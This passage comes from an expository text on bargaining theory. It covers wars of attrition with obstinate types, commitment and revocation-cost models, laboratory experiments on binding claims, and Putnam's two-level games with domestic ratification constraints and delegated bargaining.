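In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) explained such delays by supposing that each side has a small chance of being an obstinate type, a bargainer who always insists on a fixed share. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be obstinate, as subjects did in the laboratory experiments reported in *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015). Once a bargainer drops the pretence, the other side has every reason to keep holding out, so revealing flexibility amounts to conceding. Each side therefore waits for the other to give in first, a contest known as a war of attrition.

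Suppose A and B both demand 0.6 and both discount the future at 10% a year. If A concedes now, she gets 0.4. By waiting she loses 10% of that, or 0.04 a year, but if B concedes first she gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. She is willing to wait only if B is likely enough to concede. She does equally well by waiting or conceding when B concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That rate means about an 18% chance in any one year.

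If B conceded faster than this, A would never concede, and if he conceded more slowly, she would concede immediately. In equilibrium each side therefore concedes at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the general formula. If A and B demand *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>, and B's discount rate is *r*<sub>B</sub>, then A concedes at the rate

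*r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>A</sub>)/(*a*<sub>A</sub> + *a*<sub>B</sub> − 1).

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 for both.

A is indifferent between waiting and conceding at once, so she expects 0.4, the share B offered her from the start. B also expects 0.4. Each demanded 0.6 to get more than half, but together they expect only 0.8, because the delay uses up the remaining fifth of the pie. If obstinate types are rare, A and B wait two and a half years on average.

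A bargainer who has held out for a long time is more likely to be obstinate, because some ordinary bargainers would have given in by then. If the chance of obstinacy starts at 1%, it rises to about 7% after ten years and reaches 100% after about 23, by which time every ordinary bargainer has conceded. The talks fail for good only if both sides are obstinate, which happens one time in 10,000.

The sides may not be evenly matched, though. Suppose B demands 0.55 instead of 0.6, while the chance that he is obstinate stays at 1%. A now loses more by waiting, because he is offering her 0.45 instead of 0.4. She will remain willing to wait only if he concedes at a faster rate, so if he holds out, she becomes convinced sooner that he is obstinate. A is now the weaker side, and in equilibrium she gives in immediately about 40% of the time. By asking for less, B raises his expected share from 0.40 to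 0.46.

If obstinate types are very rare, the weaker side gives in immediately almost every time. Each side then wants to demand a little less than the other, and the delay disappears. Abreu and Gul showed that in this limit the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, provided there are enough different obstinate demands to imitate. With equal rates, each gets half. If A discounts at 5% and B at 10%, A gets two thirds.

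Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found a similar war of attrition without obstinate types. In their model, commitments lapse at random times, and a party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and agree once one of these lapses. More patient and less risk-averse bargainers get more on average. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner, presumably because a free party then expects a shorter wait for the other's commitment to lapse too, and so has to be offered more.

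### When rival commitments still lead to a deal

The 2008 result assumes that a larger claim is as likely to hold as a smaller one, that the parties have only one chance to agree, that their deal sets no precedent, and that neither can do without the other's consent. These are strong assumptions, and changing any of them can remove the impasse.

Dutta objected to the first assumption, because a larger claim leaves the other side less reason to concede. Suppose A claims 0.8 and B claims 0.6, and both face the same revocation cost, which they learn only after making their claims. B's claim leaves 0.4 for A, but A's claim leaves only 0.2 for B. If the cost is 0.3, A would still gain by conceding and B would not, so A concedes.

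With a cost of 0.1, either side would rather concede than end in deadlock, so it isn't obvious which will. Dutta assumes that each observes the costs with a tiny error. They therefore can't coordinate perfectly on who gives in, and conceding is the safer choice for the one who has been offered more, which is again A. Each side therefore wants to make the smaller of two incompatible claims, and they keep undercutting each other until the claims are compatible.

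In this version of the model, two sides that face the same uncertain cost never reach an impasse. If their costs are independent, an impasse is still impossible when high costs are likely enough, meaning that each cost is at least as likely to exceed any given level as a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. But an impasse can occur if the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, as in the simplified version of Crawford's model. The size of a claim then has no effect on whether the other side can concede.

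The disagreement between these models is partly a factual one about whether backing down can have a range of costs, depending on events, or is either free or unthinkable. Dutta thinks the costs in political disputes often do vary with events, and that both sides usually learn them before either has to concede. His example is a dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither could know which side the public would take. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose far more than the government by retreating, and the government backed down. The case fits the theory, but it can't show how often such disputes end this way.

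A second chance to agree can also help. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta let the players make new claims whenever both stick to incompatible claims. Conceding carries a penalty for each unit given up, *k*<sub>A</sub> for A and *k*<sub>B</sub> for B. Each round of delay also reduces what A would get by a fraction *d*<sub>A</sub> and what B would get by a fraction *d*<sub>B</sub>.

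Suppose they expect to agree on *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B, now or in the next round, and A considers asking for an extra amount *e*. If B gives in, he loses *e* plus a penalty of *k*<sub>B</sub>*e*. If he refuses and she stands firm, the delay costs him *d*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *x*). He therefore gives in if *e* is small enough. But A must also be truly committed, which means that the penalty for retreating, *k*<sub>A</sub>*e*, has to be larger than her own loss from delay, *d*<sub>A</sub>*x*. Her demand succeeds if

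*d*<sub>A</sub>*x*/*k*<sub>A</sub> < *e* < *d*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *x*)/(1 + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

A small extra demand doesn't bind her, and a large one makes B prefer to wait. The split is stable if no amount lies between these limits, and if the same is true for B. When both penalties are very large, only one split passes both tests:

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*k*<sub>A</sub>/*d*<sub>A</sub>)/(*k*<sub>B</sub>/*d*<sub>B</sub>).

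If two players are equally patient, the one whose penalty is twice the other's gets two thirds of the pie. A player who loses half as much as the other from each round of delay also gets two thirds if their penalties are equal.

In this case, the two sides agree immediately, but only if they avoid plans that both would want to replace. Dutta associates this condition with bargainers who know each other well. Without it, the same game has equilibria with delay, in which the players open with extreme demands and gradually soften them. They still divide the whole pie eventually, but the delay reduces its value.

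How long commitments last also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) considered two sides that take turns to make offers through delegates. Before every round, each side can set its delegate a new limit, at a small cost that rises with the share claimed. The proposer has no reason to set one, because it can offer whatever the other side has committed to, as long as what remains is worth at least as much to it as waiting. Knowing this, the other side commits to the most that the proposer would be willing to give.

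The two sides agree at once, and the one that receives the first offer gets the larger share. If each round of delay shrinks the pie's value by 10% and the talks can go on for many rounds, the responder gets about 0.53 of the pie and the proposer 0.47. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed. The sides avoid an impasse because both know whose turn it is and neither stays bound after the round ends.

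In Pei's model, two parties bargain over a new pie in every period, and their last division becomes the default when neither commits. A concession can therefore hurt a party in later periods by setting a precedent. If the parties are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period, even though one might expect the risk of a bad precedent to make them more aggressive. Each commits to protect itself from such a precedent, and a party that tries to take everything usually meets a committed opponent and gets nothing that period.

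The arrangement works only if both sides randomize a little. If B were certain to commit to half, A could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, but then B would be tempted to claim everything. So each occasionally stays flexible or claims the whole pie. The model also has wasteful equilibria, and if the default changes for reasons outside the parties' control, they again either commit to claiming everything or don't commit at all.

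The last of the four assumptions is that everyone has to consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studies three or more players who divide a pie by voting. Before each round, every player can declare the minimum share they will accept in return for their vote, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division. If the proposal fails, they try again in the next round, when the pie is worth less to them.

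When agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make the most aggressive declarations they can, each betting that everyone else's will fail. A proposal can then pass only if at most one player is bound. If declarations bind half the time, three players agree in half of the rounds, but ten players agree in only about one round in a hundred. If declarations bind 90% of the time, even three players agree in fewer than 3% of rounds.

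More moderate declarations can also be an equilibrium under unanimity, but only if they are likely enough to bind. A player who asks for more can get it only when someone else's declaration fails. If failures are common, asking for more becomes worthwhile, and the moderate declarations are no longer an equilibrium. The more players there are, the more reliable the declarations have to be.

Miettinen and Vanberg found no delay in any equilibrium where players behave the same way in every round, provided the rule requires less than unanimity. This holds even if the rule requires all votes but one. With three players and majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote and will seek it from the player who asks for less. A player who has declared a high minimum can get into the deal by asking for slightly less than the other, who can then do the same. This competition lowers the declared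 minimums until they no longer obstruct a deal.

This is an argument for relaxing unanimity in bodies such as the Council of the European Union, which requires it for some decisions. But unanimity also protects members from decisions that would harm them. The model omits that benefit because it covers only the division of a fixed gain. Relaxing unanimity also cannot help in a sale between two people, because the deal needs both the buyer and the seller.

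## Do people who can bind themselves get more in experiments?

In bargaining experiments, people who can bind themselves usually do somewhat better than people who can't, but they rarely claim the lopsided shares that the models predict. With practice, they can avoid most impasses, even when both sides commit.

### Dividing 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs. Each student stayed a proposer or a responder for all 16 rounds and had a new partner in each round. If a pair failed to reach a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a deal was worth an extra 10 euros to the pair.

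A third of the students played a plain ultimatum game. The proposer offered a whole number of euros, and the responder, without seeing the offer, named the smallest offer she would accept. In a second version, the responder named this minimum first and the computer showed it to the proposer. She could raise it afterwards but not lower it, so it was a commitment. In a third version, both players made binding claims at the same time, and then the proposer made his offer.

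If everyone cares only about money, the responder in the plain game accepts anything, and the proposer keeps all 12 euros. When only the responder can commit, she should claim 10. The proposer then gets 2 euros whether or not he agrees, and the theory assumes he agrees.

When both can commit, the proposer has no good reason to do so. Suppose he expects her to claim 6. He gets 6 if he also claims 6, but he can get the same by waiting to see her claim and then offering her 6. If she surprises him by claiming 7, waiting gives him 5, while his own commitment would cause an impasse and leave him with 2. So he should wait, and a responder who understands this should again claim 10. (Any two claims that add up to 12 can also be an equilibrium, as long as the proposer claims at least 2 and each side is sure of the other's claim.)

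No responder claimed 10, and the most common claim was exactly 6, half the money. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at about 6.4 euros, which is probably too high because their statistical method treats a claim of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 7. The table shows the average payoffs in euros that their fitted trends imply for the end of the experiment.

| Who could commit | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
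|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Only the responder | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Both | 6.1 | 6.0 |

(The last row adds up to slightly more than 12 because the trends are straight lines fitted to all 16 rounds.)

Responders who could commit earned about 2.3 euros more than responders who couldn't. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed, and proposers' payoffs were much the same in all three versions. A deal was worth 12 euros to a pair and an impasse 2. Pairs in the plain game, where neither player could commit, earned about 9.5 euros on average, so about a quarter of them were still failing to agree. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the plain game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could.

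When only responders could commit, commitment brought their earnings level with proposers' but did not put them ahead. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more, but chance could easily explain the small difference in payoffs over the 16 rounds (*p* = 0.507). When both sides could commit, proposers earned 0.35 euros more on average, perhaps because impasses in the early rounds still paid them 2 euros. The abstract of the journal version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), says only that the payoff differences between the two sides did not match the theory.

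### Were the responders timid?

Committed responders were at least as aggressive as proposers in the plain game, if we measure how much each claimed of the 10 euros that a deal created. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their advantage less aggressively, which is true in total euros. The average proposer in the plain game tried to keep about 7.2 of the 12 euros, while most committed responders claimed about 6. But the proposer already had 2 euros without a deal, so he was claiming only about 5.2 of the 10 that a deal created, while a responder who claimed 6 was claiming 6 of them. Chlaß and Miettinen make the same adjustment in one of their predictions, adding 2 euros to the responder's claim before comparing it with the proposer's. The puzzle is why neither side came close to claiming all 10.

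In the plain game, the proposer has to guess the lowest offer the responder will accept, but when she commits to a minimum, he knows it. Some of the extra deals may have come from this information rather than from her being bound. A version in which responders announced a minimum but could still accept less would have separated the two effects.

### How tightly people bind themselves

Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, came closer to separating them. In their ultimatum game, the responder announced a minimum acceptable offer and chose how much it would cost her to go back on it.

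As with the house buyer's forfeit, a cost that is too small doesn't bind the responder. If she announces a minimum of 6 euros, she will refuse every lower offer only if revoking that minimum would cost her at least 6 euros.

Proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible, so the strength of the commitment seems to have mattered as well as the announcement. Yet fewer than 40% of responders chose such a cost. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose one that was too low.

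These responders might have wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a high minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that this was not the reason. Chlaß and Miettinen did find some caution of this kind, as their responders claimed about 0.3 euros less when the proposer could commit too.

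### Holding a final offer in reserve

People may also gain from a power to commit that they never use. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) asked pairs of students to act as two department heads dividing a salary budget. A quiz determined which one was the high performer. The company had given high performers 75% of the budget in previous years, so an equal split and a 75/25 split were both natural claims.

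The pairs had ten minutes to exchange proposals and messages. In one version, the high performer could stop the talks at any time by making a final offer, which the other could only accept or reject. High performers averaged 55% of the budget without this option and 60% with it, although only 3 of the 29 who had the option used it. Those three averaged 69%, and the other 26 averaged 58%.

The option made no difference to the opening offers, but it affected how low performers replied to them. When the high performer opened, the low performer's counter-offer left the high performer 45% of the budget on average if he had no final-offer option, and 54% if he had one. The experiment was small, and the difference between 55% and 60% was barely significant in a one-sided test, but it was in the direction Schelling would have expected.

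In a third version, the high performer had to make a single final offer with no talks beforehand. Accepted offers gave high performers 64% on average, but two of the 28 pairs reached an impasse, while none did when the final offer was optional. With the impasses included, high performers' expected payoff was the same in both versions.

### Penalties that show confidence

In the house sale, the seller already knew what the buyer would gain. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested a commitment that could also reveal something the other side didn't know. Their 2,041 online participants acted out a dispute over a defective phone. Only the seller knew whether a court would make him pay 50 or 150 points. He made one settlement offer, and if the buyer rejected it, they went to trial at a cost of 30 points each.

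Some sellers could promise to pay an extra penalty to a research fund if the case went to trial. The penalty equalled the value of the defect, which was 50 points for a seller with a strong case and 150 for a seller with a weak one. Sellers with weak cases have more to lose by making this promise, so a seller who makes it should find it easier to convince the buyer that the seller's case is strong.

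Participants knew they were playing against a computer that always made the rational choice. When the computer was the seller and offered 20 points, human buyers accepted 13.9% of the time without the penalty and 19.4% of the time with it. The theory predicted a much larger rise, from about 38% to 68%.

This difference would matter a great deal to a seller with a strong case. If the buyer rejects his offer, he loses 80 points without the penalty and 130 with it. If buyers accepted at the predicted rates, a seller who offered 20 would lose about 57.5 points on average without the penalty and 55.5 with it, so committing himself would save him 2 points. At the actual acceptance rates, he would lose about 72 points without the penalty and 109 with it, because the commitment made buyers only slightly more likely to accept.

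Only 32% of human sellers with a strong case and 24% of those with a weak case made the promise. The predicted gain was small and disappeared for offers above about 30 points. Most sellers with strong cases offered more than that, so they had little reason to add the penalty.

The option to promise a penalty could also hurt sellers who didn't use it. When a computer playing the seller offered 120 points, the most a buyer could get from a trial, buyers accepted 92% of the time if no penalty was available and 86% of the time if the seller could have promised one but hadn't. Guerra and colleagues think that buyers took the missing promise as a bad sign.

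### A threat without a commitment

A person who makes a threat may still decide not to carry it out. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) studied such threats in an online experiment, *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*. Two players had one minute to divide 100 tokens in any way except equally. If they failed to agree, each received a known amount between 30 and 60 tokens. In some versions, one player could then destroy most of these tokens, leaving the partner with nothing and herself with 9.

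Carrying out the threat would cost her at least 21 tokens, and nothing obliged her to do it. She was like a house buyer who swears she won't pay more than $16,000 but hasn't bet anyone that she won't. She also couldn't build a reputation for using the option, because the computer formed new anonymous pairs each round and no partner learned until the end whether she had used it.

Players who could bind themselves did not generally earn more than players who could not, and their partners earned less. Some players did bind themselves, which reduced both sides' earnings. The option also led to more agreements, but mostly in cases where the pair would have been better off without one. For example, two players who would each receive 60 tokens without a deal lose 20 between them by agreeing to divide 100.

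In another version, the player had to arm the option before using it, and her partner could see her do so. Arming it did not commit her to using it, and the harmful effects were even stronger. Arming helped only against partners who were bargaining especially hard, some of whom then became more willing to compromise. The experiment shows that the power to cause damage is a poor substitute for commitment, but it did not test what happens when players can bind themselves to use that power.

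### Pretending to be obstinate

Embrey and colleagues tested Abreu and Gul's model of obstinate types by introducing obstinate players into a laboratory game. Participants copied these players' demands to appear obstinate themselves, broadly as the model predicts.

In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) asked whether people still pretend to be obstinate when the other side can walk away. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after each round. Some participants knew they might be facing a computer that always demanded 70%. In some versions, a player could leave the talks, which gave each side a third of the pie.

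A player who can leave with a third of the total has no reason to accept the 30% offered by an obstinate opponent who demands 70%. Pretending to be obstinate is then pointless, because the other side will leave instead of conceding. Participants seem to have understood this, since they copied the 70% demand much less often and reached agreement sooner when they could leave.

But this effect on imitation appeared only when participants knew about the computer players. Without computer players, some people were still stubborn, but the chance to leave didn't measurably change how many others copied them. The tactic appears to depend on bargainers sharing the belief that obstinate opponents exist and the same expectation of what those opponents would demand. Experimenters can easily create these beliefs in a laboratory, but they are harder to create in a real negotiation, where nobody announces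 how many people at the table cannot concede.

Participants also walked away more often than the model predicts. Some left with a third of the pie when they could have had more by accepting an unequal offer. The money lost this way cancelled out the savings from quicker agreements.

### Why people claim so little

This willingness to give up money to avoid an unequal deal may explain the modest claims. If a proposer may reject an unfair demand out of spite, a sensible responder will not claim 10 of the 12 euros. There is some support for this in how buyers treated computer opponents. They usually accepted a settlement that gave them no more than a trial would, whereas people often reject such offers from other people.

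Chlaß and Miettinen don't think a simple dislike of inequality is enough to explain the results, because proposers in the plain game were willing to ask for more than half. They also consider whether people make mistakes, and make them more often when mistakes cost less. If the responder claims 10, the proposer loses nothing by refusing, so he might refuse about half the time. If she claims 6, refusing costs him 4 euros, so he will rarely do it. This can explain why responders hold back when only they can commit. But when both can commit, it predicts that proposers will claim less than responders, because committing can only hurt a proposer, whereas by the last round the two sides were making practically the same claims.

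They prefer an explanation based on reciprocity, in which people resent being left without a chance of getting half. In their model, a player who feels this resentment subtracts a fraction *θ* of the other side's payoff from their own when they compare outcomes. Suppose the responder claims 7. If the proposer concedes, he gets 5 and she gets 7, which he values at 5 − 7*θ*. If he refuses, he gets 2 and she gets nothing. He therefore refuses if

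5 − 7*θ* < 2,

which is true when *θ* is above 3/7.

A claim of 6 causes no resentment, because the proposer can still get half. By claiming 7 instead, she gains 1 euro if he concedes and loses 6 if he doesn't, so the higher claim is worthwhile only if more than six in seven proposers would concede.

A proposer in the plain game can demand more. If he offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts as long as her *θ* is below 1. If he offers 4 instead, he gains 1 euro when she accepts and loses 5 when she refuses, since he still gets 2 without a deal. The lower offer pays if more than five in six responders would accept it, and a responder refuses it only if her *θ* is above 2/3. The model can therefore explain why proposers took more risks and failed more often. But it lets the responder safely claim exactly half because it assumes that people compare their share with half. Chlaß and Miettinen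 also point to a *θ* of 2/3 because it fits their data, so the good fit is not independent evidence for the model.

Their other explanation is that people dislike unequal power. In the plain game, the proposer can choose among many divisions while the responder can only accept or refuse, so both may feel that the responder deserves compensation. When she commits, she takes away some of the proposer's choices, so there is less to compensate her for.

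To test this, Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning. Responders who put more weight on equal rights named higher minimums in the plain game, and the connection disappeared when they could commit. The results for proposers are less convincing. In the plain game, proposers who put more weight on equal rights initially asked for more for themselves, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This effect faded to about zero by the last round. When only the responder could commit, such proposers were more generous to responders who claimed little, but the effect was about zero at the usual claim of 6.

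The experiments therefore show fairly clearly that people expect an aggressive commitment to meet resistance. They don't show the motive for that resistance, because resentment of unequal payoffs and resentment of unequal power both lead to claims near half in this game.

### Where was the impasse?

The models in the previous section predict frequent impasses when both sides try to bind themselves. In the version where both could commit, there were many impasses at first and almost none by the end. The fitted payoffs imply that about three pairs in ten failed to agree in the first round. Over the following rounds, responders made fewer claims of 7 or more, until nearly everyone on both sides claimed 5 or 6. The students learned to avoid incompatible commitments by playing the same game 16 times and seeing the result after each round, which two governments negotiating a treaty for the first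 time can't do.

The experiment also left out the main reason for impasse in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, that attempts to commit sometimes fail. The computer enforced every commitment, so no one could hope to benefit from a partner's commitment failing. If each commitment had held only half the time, a student who expected the partner to claim 6 would have had a reason to try for more.

There is little other evidence on whether commitment prevents deals. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and neither knows what contributing would cost the other. The model predicts that agreement becomes less likely when one party can commit in advance. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant after allowing for people who were not simply maximizing their own payoff.

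Equal division was also unusually easy to find in the 12-euro game. Everyone knew the total, could claim only whole euros and had received their role by chance, so claiming 6 was an obvious choice. In the house sale, the buyer and seller can't identify an equal split of the gain unless they know each other's reservation prices. The salary experiment suggests that an alternative standard affects the outcome. With a precedent for giving the high performer 75%, some pairs settled at or near that figure, which would be an extreme result in an ordinary ultimatum game.

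The small stakes may matter too. A proposer who turns down 3 euros because the responder claimed 9 gives up only 1 euro, since he gets 2 without a deal. If every amount were 10,000 times larger, refusing would cost him 10,000 euros, and he might accept despite his annoyance. A responder who expected this could safely claim more than half. Chlaß and Miettinen did not vary the amount being divided, so we can't tell from their experiment whether claims would stay near half when refusing them is expensive.

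## When does answering to a principal help a negotiator?

The students in Jena bargained for themselves, and a computer enforced their claims. Schelling's union officials and trade negotiators had no such computer, but they answered to a principal, the person or body on whose behalf a negotiator acts. A principal can bind its negotiator with a mandate, which limits what he may accept. It can instead retain final approval through a ratification constraint, a rule that a deal takes effect only if a legislature, a union's membership or some other body approves it. Or it can pay the negotiator in a way that makes him want to hold out.

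Suppose governments A and B have 100 to divide. Neither gets anything without a treaty, and left to themselves they would split it equally. But A's legislature will reject any treaty that gives A less than 60. If B knows this, it will accept 40, because the alternative is nothing. A legislature that insisted on only 45 would make no difference, because A would get 50 anyway.

A mandate of 60 leads to the same division, as long as B believes that A's delegate can't get new instructions. Pay works differently. Suppose A sets no limit but pays its delegate nothing except a tenth of whatever he wins above 60. A share of 60 is then worth no more to him than failure, so he and B are bargaining over the remaining 40. If they split that equally, A gets 80, minus a commission of 2, and B gets 20.

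### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international talks as a two-level game. A head of government sits at one table with foreign leaders and at another with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support a treaty needs at home. A sensible move at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be ruinous at the other. Putnam defines a country's win-set as the agreements that would pass at home in a yes-or-no vote. In the example, A's win-set is every treaty that gives A at least 60.

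A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements his legislature would approve. A smaller win-set can get him better terms, because the other side can't push him below what the legislature will approve. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after Schelling's remark about American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law. But a smaller win-set also makes a treaty less likely, because it may not overlap with the other side's.

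The voting rule affects the size of the win-set. Suppose the smallest shares A's legislators would vote for are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and B's legislature rejects any deal that gives B less than 30.

| Votes needed in A's legislature | Smallest share for A that passes | Division between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 | 50, 50 |
| Two thirds | 60 | 60, 40 |
| Three quarters | 65 | 65, 35 |
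| All | 80 | No treaty |

Putnam makes the same point with a diagram in which a country gains by requiring a larger majority but ends up deadlocked when it requires unanimity. In the table, half of A's legislators would have accepted 50, but under unanimity they get nothing.

If the conjecture is right, political strength at home weakens a leader's bargaining position abroad. A popular leader can get almost anything ratified, so foreign governments have a reason to help him look good to his own voters. A country that cared only about its share of the gains might even do best to send what Putnam calls a mere clerk, who lacks the influence to win support at home for a concession.

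Legislators vote after the negotiators have signed, when they can only choose between that treaty and no treaty, and this can undermine the constraint. Putnam quotes a member of Congress, Lynn Martin, who had serious worries about a tax bill in 1986 but supported it because the alternative was "the death of tax reform". If A's legislators say they want 60 but would vote for 55 rather than have no treaty, and B knows it, A may get only 55.

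Because the vote comes late, a negotiator can also promise something in good faith and fail to deliver it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price customs rule, but Congress did not ratify the change. Partners who fear such a failure want compensation. If B would get 40 from a treaty but thinks it has only an 80% chance of passing in A's legislature, the treaty is worth 32 to B on average. B may also exaggerate its doubts to get more compensation.

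A's negotiator therefore has to persuade B that the proposed treaty will pass and that one slightly better for B will not. Jimmy Carter did something like this before the Bonn economic summit of 1978. He sent a senator to see the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and later explained his political problems to Schmidt himself. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not lift controls on American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

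### When the other side is constrained too, or unsure

Early formal models of the conjecture generally gave only one side a constraint. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave one to each. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the second gets a worse one. As in Muthoo's result for revocation costs, the advantage depends on how the two sides compare.

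The result changes when the negotiators have incomplete information. Tarar found that the opposite of the conjecture can then occur. There is also an equilibrium in which they take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. A high constraint can still sometimes help a negotiator in these conditions.

A constraint could hurt a negotiator if the other side doesn't know how strict it is. Suppose B makes a single final offer without knowing whether A's legislature insists on 60 or would accept 50. Offering 60 leaves B with 40 for certain, while offering 50 leaves it with 50 unless the legislature insists on 60. B does better to offer 50 if it thinks the chance that the legislature insists on 60 is below one in five. If the legislature does insist on 60, there is no treaty, and A loses the 50 it would have had without the constraint. If B could make a second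 offer, the two sides might lose only time.

A's negotiator can't solve this by announcing the limit, since he would say the same thing if the limit were 50. Putnam notes that such claims are at least plausible, because each side usually knows its own politics better than the other does. But governments seem to be bad at checking them. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Putnam also cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that leaders seldom tried to assess the other side's internal divisions and did badly when they tried. This suggests that incomplete information is the normal case.

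### Divided legislatures

So far A's legislators have all wanted as large a share as possible and have differed only in how much they would settle for. Putnam thought that in such cases the hawks at home strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, though they also raise the risk of a failed vote. When people at home want different things, their division can make an agreement easier to reach.

He gives an example with two possible treaties, a northern and a southern one. Suppose 45% of legislators would vote for the northern treaty but prefer no treaty to the southern one. Another 45% have the opposite view, and the last 10% would vote for either. Either treaty can therefore pass with 55%. If instead 90% supported only the northern treaty, only that treaty could pass. A united legislature thus gives its negotiator a firmer position, because the other government has fewer treaties to choose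 from.

The leader of a divided country may also want to escape his constraint. At Bonn, Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of Germany's national product and publicly acted as though the other governments had forced it on him. Putnam's research suggests that he privately favored the stimulus but would have struggled to get it past his finance ministry, his coalition partners and the banks without the summit. American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy likewise invited foreign negotiators to press the United States harder over its oil imports. The conjecture assumes that a negotiator and his opponent want opposite things, but in these cases they partly wanted the same thing.

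In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys worked out which divisions at home help a negotiator. Legislators can reject an acceptable treaty because they expect a better one later. Most earlier models left this out and assumed that a legislature approves any treaty it prefers to the status quo. In those models, legislators who badly need a treaty can't help their negotiator, because they would approve anything. Humphreys allowed for such rejections in a model where two negotiators take turns making offers, a ratifier must approve the result, and all three prefer any deal to none.

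One of Humphreys's examples shows how powerful such a ratifier can be. Suppose A and B divide 100, B makes the first offer, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both. Without a ratifier, B offers A about 47. Now suppose that A's legislature receives a small fixed fraction of A's share and loses only 1% from each round of delay. It will reject anything below about 91, because it would do better by waiting for A's next turn to make an offer, so B offers about 91. These are the same terms B would get by bargaining directly with the patient legislature. Humphreys concludes that a negotiator would benefit from promising a patient ratifier part of his winnings.

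This advantage disappears if the ratifier has no interest in how the 100 is divided. A legislature that received none of A's share would gain nothing by holding out, and A would be back to 47. The advantage also disappears if the legislature is no more patient than A's negotiator.

When the talks cover several issues, it also matters which ones the legislature and its negotiator disagree on. Suppose governments A and B disagree over tariffs but want the same food standards. A's negotiator gains if his legislature has more extreme views on tariffs than he does, because B must concede on tariffs to satisfy it. But if A's legislature wants different food standards from both governments, B can win its approval by changing the standards, which doesn't help A's negotiator. Humphreys found that a negotiator benefits from dissent in his own camp on issues that divide the two negotiators, and from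 unity in his camp on issues they agree on.

A ratifier can also leave both negotiators worse off. In another of Humphreys's examples, the negotiators are so impatient that each would accept the other's favorite terms rather than wait a round. Without a ratifier, they get payoffs of 9 and 10 when the second makes the offer. A patient ratifier would refuse those terms, so the second negotiator has to change them, and she chooses the change that lowers her own payoff least. That change lowers the other negotiator's payoff most, and they end up with 8.3 and 9.7. Such losses occur only when negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. Otherwise, the model supports the Schelling conjecture.

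A treaty also divides the gains within each country. In *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024), two groups bargain over a fixed sum, and each has its own rule for how many of its members must approve a deal. A group that requires a larger majority gets more in total and shares it more equally, presumably because a deal that leaves many members with nothing cannot pass. The number of members doesn't affect a group's total, though larger groups divide theirs less equally. In an earlier version, Sethi and Yoo concluded that smaller groups get more, which would have given dictatorships an advantage over democracies.

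They also found that delegation reduces a group's expected share and makes the division within it less equal, though including more members in the delegated committee reduces the inequality. Delegation here means that only some members can influence the proposals. A mandate was useful because it limited what the group would accept, and delegation adds no such limit. The other side may also be able to favor some members at the expense of the rest. The University of Utah illustrates this with an old treaty between the United States and Mexico. Mexico could have proposed terms that suited Texas and hurt California, but it needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far it could play one state off against another.

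### Paying someone to be stubborn

A principal who relies on pay must deal with a delegate who has his own interests. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, analyzed this for a seller who hires a salesman. The salesman earns a commission on whatever he gets above a minimum price, so a higher minimum makes him hold out for more, as it did for A's delegate. If the seller knew what each buyer would pay, she could refuse to reward anything less and take the entire gain. But only the salesman learns this, when he meets the buyer, and the seller can't count on him to tell her.

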